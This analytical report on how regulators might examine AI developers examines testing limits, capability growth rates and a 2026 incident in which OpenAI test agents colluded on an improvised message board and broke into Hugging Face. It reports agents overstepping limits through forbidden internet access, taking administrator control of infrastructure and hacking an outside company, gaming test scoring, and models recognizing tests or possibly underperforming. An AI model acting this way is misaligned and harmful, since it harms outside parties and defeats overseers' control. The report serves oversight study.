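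Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to break into computer infrastructure during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT customers get. An examiner who tested only the customer version could therefore badly underestimate the danger inside the company.

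By the formula that device inspectors can use, an examiner would need about 300 clean runs to rule out, with 95 percent confidence, that the model tries this in 1 percent of internal runs. To rule out a rate of 0.01 percent, the examiner would need about 30,000.

Testing one agent at a time can also miss dangerous capabilities. METR found that agents working together reached milestones that they could not have reached alone, so an accurate score for a single agent would have understated what the group could do. Models can also behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested, and OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports more signs that the model recognizes tests.

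Evaluators have some ways to check whether a result is misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that METR gave OpenAI while evaluating GPT-5. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in its measurements. METR also used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review revealed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose.

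The checklist depends on honest and well-informed answers from the developer. A government examiner could ask the same questions, with a legal penalty for false answers, and check the answers against internal records.

### A year between examinations

A thorough examination can go out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that the "time horizon" of AI models doubles about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. Over *m* months, the time horizon grows by a factor of:

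2^(*m* / 3.6)

For 12 months this is 2^3.33, or about 10. The table applies the same rate to periods from older regimes and new laws.

| Period | Example | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | The longest access that the federal order requests before a release | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | New York's default interval for summaries of risks from internal use | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | The shortest usual interval between a healthy bank's ratings | 10 times |
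| 16 months | From Silicon Valley Bank's findings on access to cash to its failure | 22 times |
| 18 months | The longest usual interval between a healthy bank's ratings | 32 times |

METR estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026. If the trend continued for a year, the figure would be about 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks. An examiner who concluded this December that a model could not sustain a long cyberattack would have little reason to rely on that conclusion a year later.

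The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. If the 3.6-month estimate were off by 10 percent, horizons would grow between 8-fold and 13-fold a year, a range that would make little difference to an examiner's plans. The horizons are less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too high or too low.

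The significance of a tenfold increase in time horizon depends on where it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for models. The best models are now well beyond that range, so this finding is a stronger reason to discount early progress than to discount the next tenfold increase.

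A more serious objection is that benchmarks may not reflect real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolations predicted tasks 33 times longer than models could do at OpenAI and 41 times longer than they could do at Google. The length of tasks models could do at OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

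If Naam is right, examiners have more time than the table suggests before models can handle messy, open-ended projects. That may not be true of hacking, because a model can often tell whether an attack worked and try again, much as it can on a benchmark.

Regulators could deal with this uncertainty by tying examinations to changes in capability instead of the calendar. For instance, a developer might have to notify examiners whenever a model's time horizon on hacking tasks had doubled since their last visit. At the rate METR reports, this would happen three or four times a year, and visits would become less frequent if progress slowed. METR also finds these capabilities increasingly hard to measure, so regulators would also need to set a maximum interval between visits.

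### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

The July break-in is a good test case because OpenAI and METR have both published detailed accounts of it. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

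OpenAI had several warnings before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test |
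| July 4 and 5 | Artifactory, which supplied software to the agents, failed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control | OpenAI took it offline and fixed the flaws it knew about, then resumed cyber tests on July 7 |

OpenAI stopped the test only after another alert on July 19, six days after the main attack ended.

Hacking was in scope, on the agenda and being tested. OpenAI's main failure was not acting on what its own staff had seen, and it acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The attack grew out of a test, so more testing alone would not have prevented it. Regulators that require tests with safeguards turned off should also examine where those tests take place, including their own laboratories.

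Only OpenAI has described the warnings from May and June in detail. METR worked with Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, and three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13, and almost all the transcripts the investigators read dated from July 7 or later. Earlier training runs, the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's response were out of scope.

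OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's account. METR wrote that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions had been removed. It accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the transcripts and warned that these agents were often unreliable. It also admitted that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some editing decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

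### What each kind of examiner would have been looking at

The table gives a best guess at what each kind of examiner might have discovered before July 11, based on how that kind of examiner normally works and what OpenAI has since disclosed.

| Examiner | Probable focus before July 11 | Chance of coming across the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Resident team, as at a large bank | Incident records, and meetings with security and safety staff | Fairly good, since some staff had known since late May |
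| Inspector on a yearly visit, as at a device maker | A sample of tests and closed incidents | Low, unless the visit fell in the right weeks |
| EU AI Office | Voluntary answers about risk assessment and security | Low, because the office could not yet demand documents |
| US and British government testers | Models that developers chose to share | Low, though testing this model might have revealed its hacking ability |
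| Data protection authority | Personal data used in training or exposed to users | Very low |
| Embedded evaluator | Unreleased models and internal transcripts | Fairly good, if access extended to these tests |

Timing would have been a serious obstacle for the yearly inspector. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first had unintended internet access on May 26, 46 days before they began breaking into Hugging Face. A randomly scheduled yearly visit would have had about a one in eight chance of starting in that period. An inspector who came in April would have been too early to see any of the three warnings, and by September the attack had already been in the news.

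Resident examiners would have been there throughout, but they might not have reacted differently. OpenAI's responders knew about the message board on June 27 and still thought the test could continue. An examiner with less technical knowledge could easily have accepted their explanation. A rule requiring the company to stop any test in which an agent reached the internet without permission would have given her firmer grounds to ask why this one was still running.

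OpenAI has adopted roughly this kind of rule. After one of the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. An examiner could check compliance from the times of the alerts and pauses, without judging how dangerous each episode was.

OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This is plausible, but the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident, and an alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it.

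Someone who checked the quality of the test might have found another clue. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 percent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. According to METR, many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had unintentionally been given impossible tasks.

A bank validator normally asks whether a test can measure what it is meant to measure. Asking this could have led someone to remove the impossible tasks. It is uncertain whether that would have prevented the attack, because OpenAI also found that agents had learned to cheat during training.

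### What other channels catch

Skeptics of examinations can point out that Hugging Face discovered the break-in through its own monitoring, not through an examiner. Willison's chronology shows that the company published its account five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Incident reports, whistleblowers and outside researchers may also cost the public less than a permanent team of examiners.

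Legal demands made after an incident can produce much more information than a company has disclosed publicly. California's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30 and sued the company on November 16. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

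The two counts may define an incident differently, so the allegation does not prove concealment. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has been open about its investigation. But if the figures are right, anyone who relied on voluntary disclosure would have known about roughly a third of the incidents.

Some OpenAI employees noticed the problem in May, so a whistleblower could have acted earlier than anyone outside the company. There is no public evidence that anyone reported it to a regulator. Those employees may not have realized how serious it was, in which case a reporting channel would have done little good.

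Outside researchers can explain an incident better than a short official report. METR wants independent investigators to trace serious misbehavior to its causes, including the training that may have encouraged it, and to assess whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. These investigations could show examiners what to look for at other companies.

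Legislators could also respond to examiners' blind spots by writing a complete list of risks and duties into the law. This would make it harder for officials to ignore a subject, but legislators have blind spots too. New York's definition of a critical safety incident might not cover the Hugging Face break-in, and China's list of 31 risks has no category for biological weapons or hacking.

Other channels could still raise the overall chance of detection. In the illustrative chain, examiners catch 30 percent of dangerous capabilities. If outsiders caught half of the rest, the total would rise to 65 percent (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5). Some of those discoveries, though, would come only after the damage had begun, as at Hugging Face. Its customers lost little, but if a model helped someone spread a deadly pathogen, the first sign outside the company might be people falling ill.

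This difference could help officials decide how to use scarce examiners. Suppose, again for illustration, that outsiders would catch 80 percent of the hacking dangers that examiners missed, but only 10 percent of the biological ones. If extra work raised the examiners' detection rate by 10 percentage points in each area, overall detection would rise by 2 points for hacking and 9 points for biology. Hacking incidents have dominated officials' questions in 2026, but an extra month of an examiner's time might do more good on biological risks, which outsiders are less likely to notice early.
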